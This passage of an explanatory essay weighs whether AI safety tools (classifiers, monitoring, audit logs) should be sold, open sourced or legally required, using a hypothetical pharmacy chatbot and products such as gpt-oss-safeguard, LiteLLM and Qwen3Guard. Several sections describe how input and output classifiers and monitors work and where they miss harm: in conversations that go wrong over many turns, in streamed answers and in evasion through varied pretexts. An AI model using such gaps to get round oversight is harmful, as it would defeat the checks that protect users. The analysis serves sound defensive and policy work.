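# Should safety tools for AI models be sold, open sourced or required by law?

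## What AI safety tools are and how they can be supplied

Safety tooling is software that companies place around an artificial intelligence (AI) model to filter, watch or record its use. It is separate from safety training, in which developers adjust the model itself to behave well, so a company can add it to a model that somebody else built. Some firms sell this software, others publish it for anyone to download, and some laws require companies to have it. The provider, which supplies the AI model or system, shares the work with the deployer, which uses that model or system to serve customers or staff. Much of the argument over who should pay for safety tooling is between providers and deployers.

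### One request, from question to record

An online pharmacy might run a customer-service chatbot on a model it rents from a provider. A customer might tell it that she cannot sleep and ask how many of her tablets would be too many. She could be a careful patient or someone at risk of an overdose.

Before the question reaches the model, a content classifier screens it. The classifier is itself a model that scores requests or responses for harmful content. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, runs one as a free online service. It returns an overall flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, including self-harm, harassment and violence. OpenAI tells deployers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block, so the pharmacy still has to decide whether a middling self-harm score should trigger a refusal, a helpline number or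 a human pharmacist. A low threshold turns away worried patients with harmless questions, while a high one lets dangerous questions through.

The model then drafts an answer, which a second check screens. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a Mozilla and Columbia University meeting, explains that input classifiers often target attempts to get round the deployer's rules, while output classifiers look for forbidden content in the model's answer. OpenAI's service delivers its scores only once the answer is complete, so a chatbot that displays its answer word by word will already have shown it to the customer.

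Each message can pass both checks while the conversation as a whole goes wrong. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) gives the example of a mental-health assistant that is instructed to recommend professional help but may fail to do so when signs of risk build up over several turns. Monitoring is meant to catch such failures. It involves watching a deployed system for misuse, failures or unusual behaviour, while it runs or soon afterwards. At the pharmacy, monitoring might reveal that one account has asked about the same drug forty times under different pretexts, or that the chatbot's advice changed after the provider updated the model.

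Monitoring is a looser term than classification. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to divide monitoring into six kinds: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, whether it is open to attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and what its wider effects on people are. A deployer can buy an excellent product for checking that the service stays up and still have nothing for checking whether it is open to attack and misuse.

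The last tool is the audit log, a protected record of who did what with a system and when, used to reconstruct events later. People use the term for two different records, one of which covers administrators. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* describes this kind of log for companies that build on OpenAI's models. The log records the creation and deletion of access keys, invitations, changes to users' roles, failed logins and changes to settings, but not the questions users ask or the answers the models give. An account owner has to switch it on. OpenAI sets no fixed retention period and advises customers who need the log for their own compliance to export copies.

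The other record holds the conversations. For ChatGPT workspaces, the version that organisations give their own staff and students, OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* lists conversation message logs separately from audit logs. Only organisations on the Enterprise and Edu plans can get them, and they disappear after 30 days unless the organisation downloads them. The two records are easy to confuse because both now come through one channel: in December 2025 OpenAI added administrators' audit logs to the platform that carries its other compliance data. If a thief steals one of the pharmacy's access keys, the administrators' log helps to trace it. If the pharmacy's customer comes to harm, only a record of the conversation can establish what the chatbot told her. That record is also full of private medical detail, so keeping and sharing it requires much more care.

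### What the tools cost

Behind each tool lie several kinds of expense, and they behave very differently.

Code and weights (the trained parameters of a model) are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two safety classifiers with open weights, meaning anyone can download and run them. Their permissive licence also allows users to modify them.

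Safety tools use computing power on every message. In some of its launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of total computing power to safety reasoning. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first Constitutional Classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the company's Claude models by 23.7%, and that their successors add roughly 1%. The saving comes from a two-stage design. A probe that needs very little computing power reads the model's internal activity during each exchange, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a more demanding classifier. Such a probe needs access to the inside of the model. The provider has that access, but the pharmacy does not, because it rents the model over the internet. A deployer may therefore be unable to use the most efficient form of screening, whatever the licence allows. Free alternatives can also need a lot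 of computing power. According to Mozilla.ai's *Introducing any-guardrail*, most open filtering models come from research settings where efficiency was not the main aim.

Safety tools also include labelled data and updates. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have sorted into safe and unsafe. It isn't given the written policy they followed, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes. Extra examples can improve a classifier, even if they are synthetic. OpenAI raised an earlier model's score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale where 1 is perfect, by adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples. The newer gpt-oss-safeguard models read a written policy directly, so they don't need retraining when it changes, but OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better.

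Threats also change, so a filter that nobody updates becomes less effective even though its code stays available. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory last updated on 20 November 2026, lists five tools that are open source or have an open edition. The developers of one, LLM Guard, stopped maintaining it in July 2026, and another, Vigil, has had no new code since January 2024.

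Finally, people have to review what the software flags. Participants in workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said this review and the difficulty of hiring people qualified to do it were among the things that raise the cost of monitoring.

Different tools need different resources. A classifier needs data and computing power. Monitoring needs both, plus a good deal of skilled attention. An administrators' audit log needs no labelled examples and very little computing power, but it does need storage, protection against tampering, and time from whoever reads it.

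### Why free weights do not make a free service

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a sandwich. It is excludable if the supplier can keep out people who do not pay or qualify, as a cinema can. A public good, such as street lighting, is neither. The parts of a safety tool differ in these two properties.

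| Part | Rival? | Excludable? |
|---|---|---|
| Code and weights | No | Yes, while the supplier keeps them on its own servers; hardly, once it has published them |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled data and updates | No | Yes, until the supplier publishes them |
| Human reviewers' time | Yes | Yes |

Published code, weights and data are public goods, or close to it. Computing power and reviewers' time are private goods, and somebody has to pay for them each time they are used. When the pharmacy downloads an open classifier, it gets the published material free but has to provide the machines and staff and adapt the classifier to its own subject matter. When it uses OpenAI's free service instead, OpenAI pays for the machines and limits how many requests each customer may send, which it would not need to do if computing power were a public good.

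One problem is externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and that the parties to it therefore tend to ignore. If the pharmacy's chatbot writes a threatening message for a customer to send to an ex-partner, the ex-partner suffers but had no say in which filter the pharmacy bought. Anonymous practitioners at Rao and colleagues' workshops complained that AI makers and deployers have too little reason to worry about harm to people, and that customers have no incentive to pay extra for monitoring unless they already want it. Their remarks do not measure how common the problem is. But François and colleagues observe that where regulation is unsettled, fear for their reputation often remains a key reason developers put safety measures in place.

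A free rider benefits from a good without helping to pay for it. For example, a thousand companies can run the same open classifier while each leaves it to the others to fund the next version. Free riding leads to too little investment in making safety tools, while externalities lead to too little use of them. Making the tools free helps increase their use but may worsen the underinvestment, because it removes the revenue that would have paid for updates.

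### Price, openness and obligation

Whether a safety tool is free, whether it is open and whether the law requires it are separate questions, and almost any combination of answers is possible. Public debate tends to put "free", "open" and "required" on a single scale, with "commercial" at the far end.

OpenAI's moderation service is free but closed, so the deployer cannot inspect or copy the model. OpenAI says it will keep upgrading the model, so a pharmacy that has tuned its thresholds to the current scores may have to tune them again. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are open but expensive to run at scale. Some tools are more open than others. In the survey of filters by François and colleagues, Meta's Llama Guard comes with its weights under Meta's own licence, while WildGuard's developers also released their training data. A supplier may also give away the main program and charge for some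 features, which is called open core.

The law can require a safety tool whether it is sold or open sourced. Laws that require landlords to fit smoke alarms, for example, don't make the alarms free, and manufacturers profit from such laws. François and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act, along with rules on child abuse material and copyright, can require companies to control what goes into and comes out of their AI systems. The security company F5 already sells ready-made filters for "EU AI Act alignment", according to the Agent Security Index. Of the 17 filtering products in that directory, 12 are commercial or cloud services. The count covers only one category of tool and doesn't measure how many deployers use each product, but it suggests that free alternatives have not driven out paid ones.

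Under gated free access, which fits none of the usual labels, a supplier charges nothing but serves only applicants it has approved. The best-known case is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft began to share in 2009. It turns an image into a digital fingerprint and compares that with the fingerprints of known child abuse images. Microsoft offers the cloud version free to organisations that pass an outside vetting service. The terms of use let Microsoft decide who gets access at its sole discretion, and recheck eligibility or suspend access at any time. OpenAI also limits its own classifier for child abuse images to approved organisations.

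There are reasons to restrict access. François and colleagues point out that the laws on possessing this material make it difficult to share datasets at all. The case also shows that open code may achieve little on its own. Meta's PDQ, a program that produces similar fingerprints, is open source. But OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* explains that a deployer needs both the matching technology and a list of known fingerprints, and not every service provides both. A start-up can download PDQ within minutes, but it has nothing to compare its images with until someone approves its application for a list.

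"Required by law" can also mean several things. The lightest requirement is to have a tool that performs a certain function. For example, a pharmacy might have to record its chatbot's conversations, using any product it likes. Compliance is easy to inspect, but a company can comply with a poor tool. A law could instead require a result, such as that the chatbot never gives dangerous dosage advice, or does so no more than a set number of times, and let the pharmacy choose the method. This comes closer to what the public wants, if someone can measure the result. Requiring a specific tool avoids the need to measure results, but it gives one supplier a captive market and may remain in force after the tool stops being useful.

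The fourth duty, to supply a tool free, would bind a different party, the provider or the vendor, who would have to include, say, the conversation record in every plan. The provider can absorb the cost or raise the price of the model, in which case all customers pay for the tool, including those who would never have bought it. Someone who says that safety tools should be mandatory may mean any of these duties, and an argument for one is often a weak argument for another.

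### The question for each tool

When a content classifier is missing or weak, the harm falls first on the user who receives a dangerous answer and on other people that user may go on to hurt. Only the classifier's weights, not the work of running them, can be a public good. The question is therefore whether deployers should buy the whole service, run a shared free model at their own expense, or face a duty to screen, and whether the provider, who can often screen at the lowest cost, should do it for them.

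Poor monitoring mostly harms later victims, because an attack that nobody notices at a pharmacy continues and may spread to other companies that use the same model. François and colleagues surveyed open tools and found few for monitoring a model's safety in production. Rao and colleagues describe a quickly growing market in 2026 with both proprietary and open products. They also stress that monitoring depends heavily on the particular use, so a pharmacy's warning signs are of limited help to a bank. Free software would leave companies with most of the work of adapting monitoring to each use. The choice between selling, sharing and requiring monitoring tools is therefore largely about who pays for skilled staff and what companies must tell each other.

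A deployer without an administrators' audit log cannot trace a stolen key or a careless change of settings. It is usually the first to suffer, so it has good reason to want the log. But a missing conversation record hurts the customer who cannot prove what the chatbot told her, and the deployer may even be better off without the evidence. Whether a supplier may reserve conversation records for its more expensive plans is therefore a different question from whether it may charge for a better filter.

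## The case for selling safety tools

Safety tools cost money to run and update. A company that charges for its tool can hire people to do that work, and it has a continuing reason to do it well because dissatisfied customers can decline to renew. Sellers can also argue that if large customers pay enough, they can afford to give most of the tool to everyone else, which matters more to a small deployer such as the pharmacy.

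### What customers pay for

GitLab, which sells a platform for writing and releasing software, isn't a safety company, but some sellers of AI tools share its open-core model. According to its public handbook, GitLab earns almost all its revenue from subscriptions, after trying other business models, many of which failed. The subscriptions also pay for work on the free edition, including security fixes, a monthly release and upgrades to the outside software it depends on. GitLab has an obvious interest in crediting subscriptions for this work, but the free filter LLM Guard no longer gets work of this kind.

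Paying customers can also insist on a standard of service. LiteLLM makes a gateway, which is software that passes a company's requests to many different AI models and applies the company's own limits and filters. For customers who buy its optional round-the-clock support, LiteLLM sets a response time of one hour for the most serious failures and 72 hours for security patches. A pharmacy that downloads the free edition has no such guarantee. But the paid and free editions are the same version of the same software, with a licence key to unlock the extra features, so a fix that a bank demands can reach the pharmacy in the same release.

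Sellers also argue that competition improves the tools. If two companies sell filters, each has a reason to catch more dangerous questions than its rival, or to turn away fewer harmless ones. Competition has this effect only if customers can tell a good filter from a bad one, which is harder than it sounds.

### How open-core companies choose what to charge for

An open-core company has to decide which features to charge for. GitLab decides based on the likely buyer, the person who cares most about the feature. If that person is an "individual contributor", someone who doesn't manage others, GitLab makes the feature open source, and otherwise it charges for it.

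GitLab's *Pricing model* turns this into three plans. The free plan is for individual developers, Premium is for directors and costs $29 per user per month, and Ultimate is for executives and costs $99. Resolving two people's conflicting edits is free, because developers do it every day. Requiring a named colleague to approve each change is a Premium feature, because directors want it. Downloading all the logs from GitLab's pipelines, the automated steps that test and release code, is an Ultimate feature. Individual developers produce those logs and may also download them, but GitLab reasons that the executives responsible for compliance are the ones who benefit from having them in one place.

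GitLab concedes that every feature it charges for will matter to some individual user. It decides what to charge for by predicting who will pay, which is a sensible way to run a software business but doesn't consider people outside the customer's company. This omission hardly matters when the product is a tool for programmers. With a chatbot, though, the person who most needs the conversation record may be a patient, who will never buy anything from the company that makes the logging software.

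The rule has exceptions, all in favour of cheaper plans. When very few people yet care about a new feature, GitLab considers making it open source to attract users, provided its managers have a firm plan to add paid features later. This could suit new monitoring tools, given the complaint at Rao and colleagues' workshops that customers won't pay extra for monitoring unless they already want it.

Critics of open core worry that a company will turn away volunteers who write free versions of its paid features. GitLab says it does not refuse such contributions by default, but it weighs, among a dozen factors, whether many customers chose a paid plan for that feature. By December 2018 it had dealt with only two such contributions. It judged the code in one to be poor and found that the other copied GitLab's code exactly, including the spaces. Two cases are too few to show how GitLab would treat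 a good free replacement for a feature that sells well.

### Why two prices earn more than one

GitLab argues that a company with a good free product needs more than one paid price, because a single high price leaves too big a gap above the free version and a single low price doesn't sustain the business.

Suppose 900 small deployers would each pay up to $1,000 a year for a safety tool, 100 large ones would each pay up to $30,000, and serving one more customer costs the seller nothing.

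| Pricing | Who buys | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One low price, $1,000 | All 1,000 deployers | $1 million |
| One high price, $30,000 | The 100 large deployers | $3 million |
| Two plans, at $1,000 and $30,000 | All 1,000 deployers, if each group picks the plan meant for it | $3.9 million |

A seller that can set only one price will choose $30,000, and nine in ten deployers will go without the tool. With two plans at different prices, every deployer gets the tool and the seller earns 30% more.

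But large deployers can buy the cheap plan too, and if they all do, revenue drops to $1 million. The seller therefore leaves a feature out of the cheap plan. A large deployer will pay $30,000 for the expensive plan only if that feature is worth at least the $29,000 difference in price. The feature also has to be worth little or nothing to small deployers, or they will no longer pay $1,000 for a plan without it.

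Few features separate customers that well. If the missing feature is worth only $10,000 to large deployers, the seller can charge them at most $11,000, and total revenue is $2 million, less than the $3 million it could earn by ignoring small deployers. The two strategies earn the same revenue when the feature is worth $20,000. If it is worth less, a seller interested only in revenue will stop serving small deployers like the pharmacy.

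GitLab and LiteLLM go further and charge nothing for the basic version. In the example, that means giving up $900,000 from the small deployers. If the free version lacks a feature that large deployers can't do without, the seller still collects $3 million, as much as it would by selling only to them, and 900 small deployers get a free tool. GitLab thinks this is worthwhile because free users learn the product, recommend it to their employers and contribute code, and because cheap plans take about as much effort to sell as expensive ones. Most of GitLab's revenue comes from large enterprises on its two paid plans, so large customers do subsidize the others.

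The separation between free and paid editions is never perfect. GitLab knows of companies with more than 10,000 users on its free edition. It also charges for a feature that automatically copies projects from one installation to another, although individual developers would find it useful. GitLab feared that a large organisation would otherwise work on a free installation and copy its projects to a small paid one to use the paid features there.

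### Why audit logs separate customers so well

An audit log of administrators' actions comes close to meeting the seller's requirements. A bank may have hundreds of employees who can change a setting or issue an access key. Its auditors will want to know who did what, and its own rules may forbid software that doesn't record this. To that bank, a filter or gateway without a log is worth almost nothing, however good it is otherwise. At the pharmacy, perhaps two people have administrators' access and nobody ever asks for a record. The log also costs little to run, but the seller can charge a lot for it because some customers cannot do without it.

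LiteLLM's *Enterprise Features* gives an example log entry that records which user created a team on the gateway, when they did it, and what the settings were before and after. The log covers the creation, alteration and deletion of teams and access keys. LiteLLM's free edition lets a deployer issue keys and set budgets, but doesn't keep this log. If the pharmacy used the free edition and discovered that someone had raised the spending limit on an old contractor's key, it would have to work out what happened from its other records.

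The pharmacy's unwillingness to pay for a log is weak evidence that it doesn't need one. Small firms seldom employ anyone to think about stolen keys, and they may learn how useful a log is only after an incident. They also have fewer staff to investigate without one. So although logging is the feature that best separates the two groups, small deployers that won't pay for it can be hurt a good deal by going without it.

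### Where AI companies draw the line

Langfuse makes a monitoring platform that records what an AI application does and helps its developers evaluate the results. *Doubling Down on Open Source* (Klingen, Rawert and Deichmann, 2025) announced in June 2025 that the company was releasing its remaining product features under the permissive MIT licence. These included previously paid tools for using one model to grade another's answers, queuing answers for people to label, and experimenting with the instructions given to a model. The company said it did this partly because such features had become standard in the market and partly because it expected free access to bring trust, feedback and faster adoption.

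This is some support for the sellers' claim about competition, since rivals helped to make useful monitoring features free. But Langfuse kept charging for audit logs, for data retention policies, which control how long the software keeps records, and for automated user provisioning (SCIM), which creates and removes accounts as staff join and leave. Ordinary single sign-on (SSO), which lets staff log in to many services through one centrally managed account, stayed free. Deployers that run the software themselves still have to pay for the same features, while ordinary SSO is free. Langfuse publishes the source code of the paid modules, but they don't work without a licence key.

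LiteLLM also charges for audit logs. It once offered SSO free, but in February 2024 one of its developers, krrishdholakia, announced in *New Enterprise Tier + SSO* that SSO would become a paid feature, with six months' grace for existing users. SSO is now free for up to five users. LiteLLM said it had no plans to start charging for other free features. In future, it would put features that seemed to suit enterprises behind the licence from the start, and open them later if that proved to be a mistake. GitLab promises never to start charging for an open-source feature.

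Neither company charges for the record that matters most to the pharmacy's patient. LiteLLM's free edition logs requests and responses, and Langfuse's includes tracing, which records each step of an application's work. OpenAI, by contrast, reserves the conversation logs of ChatGPT workspaces for its Enterprise and Edu plans. A deployer that uses Langfuse can keep its conversations for free, but it needs a paid licence for the built-in controls over how long to keep them. Those controls are also valuable to a pharmacy that holds medical details.

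LiteLLM's current terms, like its earlier documentation, require an enterprise licence for moderation with Llama Guard, Meta's open-weights filter. They also require one for LiteLLM's ready-made connections to LLM Guard and to OpenAI's moderation service, which OpenAI provides free. A deployer without a licence can write its own connection using LiteLLM's free framework, so LiteLLM is charging for convenience. A bank with a team of programmers could easily do without that convenience, but the pharmacy probably couldn't. Charging for these connections is therefore a much less effective way to separate large customers from small ones than charging for an audit log, and it puts a useful filter further out of reach of the deployers least able to build a substitute.

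The pharmacy cannot easily find out what a licence would cost, because LiteLLM publishes no price for its enterprise edition. LiteLLM aims the edition at organisations with at least 100 users or ten AI applications in production, and quotes each customer a price based partly on how many requests the customer expects to send in a year. Individual quotes take the logic of two plans to its limit by letting a seller charge each customer closer to what that customer is willing to pay. They also make it harder to compare sellers.

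Large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft usually charge for their filters by the amount of text screened, so they don't need to offer a cheap plan that is deliberately incomplete. A deployer with 10,000 messages a month pays a hundredth as much as one with a million, and both get the same filter and updates. Charging by volume suits classifiers because their running costs rise with traffic. It would earn little from an administrators' log, which may gain only a few entries a week however many customers use the chatbot. The drawback is that deployers can save money by screening less. The pharmacy could halve its bill by checking its customers' questions but not the chatbot's answers.

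### Charging for something else

A seller could include the audit log in every plan and still earn as much, if its large customers need some other paid feature just as badly. Large organisations often need several such features. If a bank's rules require a log, automated provisioning and guaranteed support, the bank will still pay when the log is free, because the free edition lacks the other two.

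If the log becomes free, the seller loses money only on customers who upgraded for the log alone. If 20 of the 100 large deployers in the example above did so, they would move to the $1,000 plan, and the seller would lose 20 times $29,000, or $580,000 of its $3.9 million. A seller can roughly estimate this loss by asking its customers why they upgraded.

The replacement should be something that a small deployer can safely do without. Automated provisioning is a good candidate, because a firm with six employees can add and remove accounts by hand. Guaranteed support at night and central management of installations in several regions are also good candidates, and LiteLLM already includes both in its enterprise offer. A seller could also split the log, giving everyone a searchable record of the past 90 days and charging large customers for years of storage and a feed into their own security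 systems. This resembles the "laddered" approach in GitLab's *Tiering Strategy & Guidance for Product Managers*, in which each plan adds something to the one below.

GitLab previously charged for its scanners for finding security flaws in code, but moved them into its free edition because critics pointed out that they were open-source tools customers could run themselves without paying. GitLab considers the decision a success because outside contributions rose, customers could easily try its security products, and the free scanners gave it places to advertise the Ultimate plan. Langfuse also kept selling licences after it open sourced most of its paid features in 2025. Neither company gave revenue figures with these accounts, so they show that a seller can survive such a change, but not that the change costs nothing. Both companies also gave up features that competitors already offered free,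 whereas giving up a log that still brings in customers would cost more.

### Does safety sell?

The case for selling safety tools assumes that customers want safety enough to reward the companies that provide it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has built a company strategy on a related idea, which he calls the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic adopts responsible practices and uses "market-like forces" to get other companies to follow. Most of his evidence comes from hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice after a few recruits have done so. He says only that a similar dynamic sometimes exists with customers.

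Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that even the hiring signal may be distorted. Job applicants at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever the company is known for, so its rivals may overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. He also thinks the standard at the "top" is far too low, in which case a successful race to the top would still leave companies with inadequate standards.

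The same essay contains a better example for the sellers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei says that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning its most capable ones, until it can improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that the classifiers fell short of what more capable models require. Revenue from an entire model therefore depended on the classifiers. A provider that works this way has a strong reason to invest in better classifiers even if no customer would pay for them separately, because they let it sell a far more valuable product sooner.

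The pause does not demonstrate customer demand for safety, because Anthropic set the standard itself and could relax it. Amodei described the delays as "costly", which suggests that people were ready to buy the models without the better classifiers. In another case, the pressure came from the US government. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the two models had returned after US export controls, and that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked, in over 99% of cases, the technique that had prompted the controls. Revenue depended on a filter there too, but the government decided when the company could sell, so the case gives little support for leaving safety to buyers.

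Some customers dislike strict filters. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a post in which Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially. One was to keep its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026, while it strengthened its safeguards against cyberattacks. Another concerned its biology safeguards, which he said are strict enough that biologists joke about them and rivals sometimes use this against Anthropic when competing for customers. He was defending Anthropic's record and had reason to stress its sacrifices. Even so, these decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that safety sells. When a filter refuses a biologist's legitimate question, the biologist is worse off, while the people who benefit are those who might otherwise have died in an attack and don't know they were at risk.

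Investors responded more favorably. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The company had listed its shares only that month, and other factors may have contributed to the rise. Shareholders may also value caution for reasons that customers don't share, such as avoiding a scandal or a government ban.

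### When buyers cannot judge quality

Suppose a thorough filter costs its maker $8,000 a year per customer and a careless one costs $2,000. A pharmacy that could tell them apart would pay $12,000 for the thorough filter and $3,000 for the careless one. If it can't tell, and thinks half the filters on sale are thorough, it will pay no more than the average of those two prices, $7,500. At that price the maker of the thorough filter loses money and leaves the market. Only careless filters are then left, and the pharmacy will pay only $3,000. The economist George Akerlof described this mechanism in 1970, using second-hand cars as his example.

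Buyers find the quality of content classifiers especially hard to judge because the two kinds of mistake are not equally visible. If a pharmacy's filter wrongly blocks a harmless question, the customer complains and the pharmacy hears about it the same day, but if the filter lets a dangerous answer through, the pharmacy may never find out. A seller can therefore win business by lowering the false-positive rate, the share of safe items that a classifier wrongly flags, even if its filter catches less harm as a result. Specialists also find quality hard to judge. Anthropic has its own researchers and full access to its models, and it still had to discover that its classifiers weren't good enough.

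Independent tests would help, and so would contracts that pay the customer when a filter fails. LiteLLM advertises other assurances. It has passed a SOC 2 Type II audit, in which an outside firm examines a company's own security controls over a period of months, and it sells guaranteed response times. Both are useful, but neither shows what share of dangerous messages the filters on its gateway will catch. LiteLLM also offers a free 30-day trial of the enterprise edition. During the trial, the pharmacy would learn how often a filter annoys its customers, but it might not see a single real emergency.

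Audit logs are far easier to judge. An administrator can change a setting, look for the entry and check whether it gives the right name and time. The buyer is usually also the one who suffers if the log is missing, so ordinary commercial motives work fairly well for buyers who can afford the logs. Monitoring falls between the two. A deployer quickly notices if a monitoring service misses a chatbot outage, but not if it misses a slow and careful attack.

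Better information would not help the people outside the transaction. A stronger filter might cost the pharmacy an extra $5,000 a year and prevent $2,000 of harm to the pharmacy and $20,000 of harm to strangers. A pharmacy that knows this but considers only its own finances will still turn the filter down. Its calculation changes if the strangers can sue, and Amodei wants to keep AI companies legally liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care. But he doesn't think liability is enough without regulation, and Mowshowitz, who disagrees with him about much else, agrees.

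## The case for free and open safety tools

A finished safety tool costs almost nothing to copy, so any price will exclude somebody who would have benefited. Supporters of free and open tools also argue that one deployer's protection helps other people, that outsiders can check and adapt an open tool, and that sharing saves companies from each building the same thing.

### Who makes the case

The best-known supporter is ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that publishes free software for protecting people online. A coalition of technology companies and foundations launched it at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, according to Common Crawl's *Opening the Gates to Online Safety* (2025). ROOST wants safety software to be free to organisations of any size, open to audit and governed by the people who use it. In *Strengthening the Global Safety Commons* (2026), which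 announces a partnership with the Canadian research institute Mila, ROOST objects to safety technology being "a trade secret or a luxury reserved for the largest tech giants".

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave a small grant to the Columbia University research that became ROOST. In *ROOST*, Surman and Bdeir explain that Mozilla wants nonprofit AI organisations to complement and counterbalance the big commercial labs. They also recall a 2023 open letter from Mozilla and Columbia, with more than 1,800 signatures, that called openness "an antidote not a poison". Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download, goes further in *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025), arguing that "safety cannot scale if it remains proprietary" because users cannot see or contest the blind spots in rules that a few companies write in private.

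The Columbia meeting's report, by François and colleagues, drew on more than 45 people from academia, industry, civil society and government. It concludes that openness can improve safety by allowing independent scrutiny and letting different communities shape their own safeguards. But these supporters overlap a good deal. François now runs ROOST, and her co-authors include ROOST's head of product and staff from Mozilla and Hugging Face. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of how widely others share the view.

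### What companies have released

Five releases show what the supporters have in mind. The first three are content classifiers, Osprey is for monitoring, and Coop manages human review.

| Tool | Maker | What it does | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI, 2025 | Judges text by a policy that the deployer writes | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen Team, 2025 | Sorts text into fixed categories | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
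| Shieldstral | Mistral AI, 2026 | Answers the deployer's yes/no question about text or an image | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| Osprey | Discord, through ROOST | Checks events such as logins and messages against written rules | Open source, Apache 2.0 |
| Coop | ROOST | Sends flagged items to human reviewers and records their decisions | Open source, free to run and adapt |

Apache 2.0 is a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the material, even in a paid product. It offers no warranty, and the owner can't revoke it for copies already released. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* therefore describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a shared resource that nobody can withdraw.

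The owner of a free service can shut it down. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments for toxicity at no charge. Jigsaw will close it on 31 December 2026, and says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it will not directly help users move to another tool. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call the service the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in several research fields in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. Researchers who relied on it cannot keep it running themselves, whereas they could keep running a model whose weights they had downloaded.

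Discord, a chat platform, built Osprey for its own safety staff. At the pharmacy, an Osprey rule might flag any account that asks about the same drug more than ten times in a day. Coop began as a commercial product called Cove, which ROOST bought and rewrote. It places flagged items in queues, shows reviewers the context and can report child abuse material to the US clearinghouse for them. According to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, administrators can set up single sign-on and detailed permissions. LiteLLM charges for single sign-on beyond five users, but a supplier with different funding, such as ROOST, can offer it for free. However, Coop's records cover reviewers' decisions, so the pharmacy could not use them to find out who changed an access key on its AI gateway.

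### Fixed categories and written rules

The three classifiers differ in who decides what counts as harmful. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine categories, including violence, self-harm and copyright violation. The model names a category for each text and rates the text safe, controversial or unsafe. To find controversial examples for training, the team built pairs of models, one stricter than the other, and looked for texts on which the two disagreed. A deployer can block controversial texts or let them through, and can ignore a category, but the model wasn't designed to let deployers add their own rules.

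The pharmacy needs such a rule because it wants the chatbot to tell customers the maximum dose printed on the leaflet, but to call a pharmacist if someone mentions distress or asks about taking more. None of the nine categories makes that distinction. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of content that is appropriate in a cybersecurity research tool but deeply harmful on a mental-health platform. Most classifiers would label it the same way in both places.

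With gpt-oss-safeguard, the pharmacy would supply its written rule along with each message. The model works through the rule and returns a decision with its reasoning, which staff can read when they disagree with the result. Shieldstral takes a shorter route. The pharmacy writes a question, such as "Does this customer ask about exceeding the recommended dose?", and the model computes how strongly it favours "yes" and "no" as the next word. If those two strengths are *y* and *n*, the score is

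*s* = e^*y* / (e^*y* + e^*n*)

Equal strengths give a score of 0.5, the standard threshold for flagging a message. If *y* is 2 and *n* is 0, the score is about 0.88. The pharmacy can change the question or the threshold without retraining the model.

Shieldstral was trained on pairs that attach the same text to different questions, so that it would learn to follow new questions. For example, one text encourages somebody to burn a place down while people are asleep. The correct answer is "yes" when the question is about physical violence and "no" when it is about a neighbouring category, so the model can't succeed just by recognising that the text is nasty. In a test with unfamiliar categories, adding such pairs raised the share of violations caught from 46% to 95%, but also increased false alarms.

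Written rules also matter where people disagree about the facts. One Qwen3Guard category, "Politically Sensitive Topics", covers false information about governments, historical events and public figures. Several Qwen models voted on the labels for unlabelled training data, using a small set of human judgments as a reference. A newspaper that disputes how Qwen3Guard treats a historical claim can only ignore the category or retrain the model, whereas with a classifier that accepts written rules, it could write its own definition.

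Someone still has to write the policy that a safety tool applies. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, so OpenAI published ready-made policies on six risks to teenagers, including dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay. The policies work with OpenAI's open safety tool and with other reasoning models, and anyone may adapt them. Hugging Face had complained that OpenAI released the tool openly but not the policies behind its own safety systems. The published policies partly address that complaint, though OpenAI says they still don't reflect the full extent of its internal ones.

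Companies that can write their own rules can write lax ones. For example, a company that profits from intense roleplay between teenagers and its companion chatbot could delete the policy on such roleplay and still advertise that it uses OpenAI's classifier.

### Whom a price keeps out

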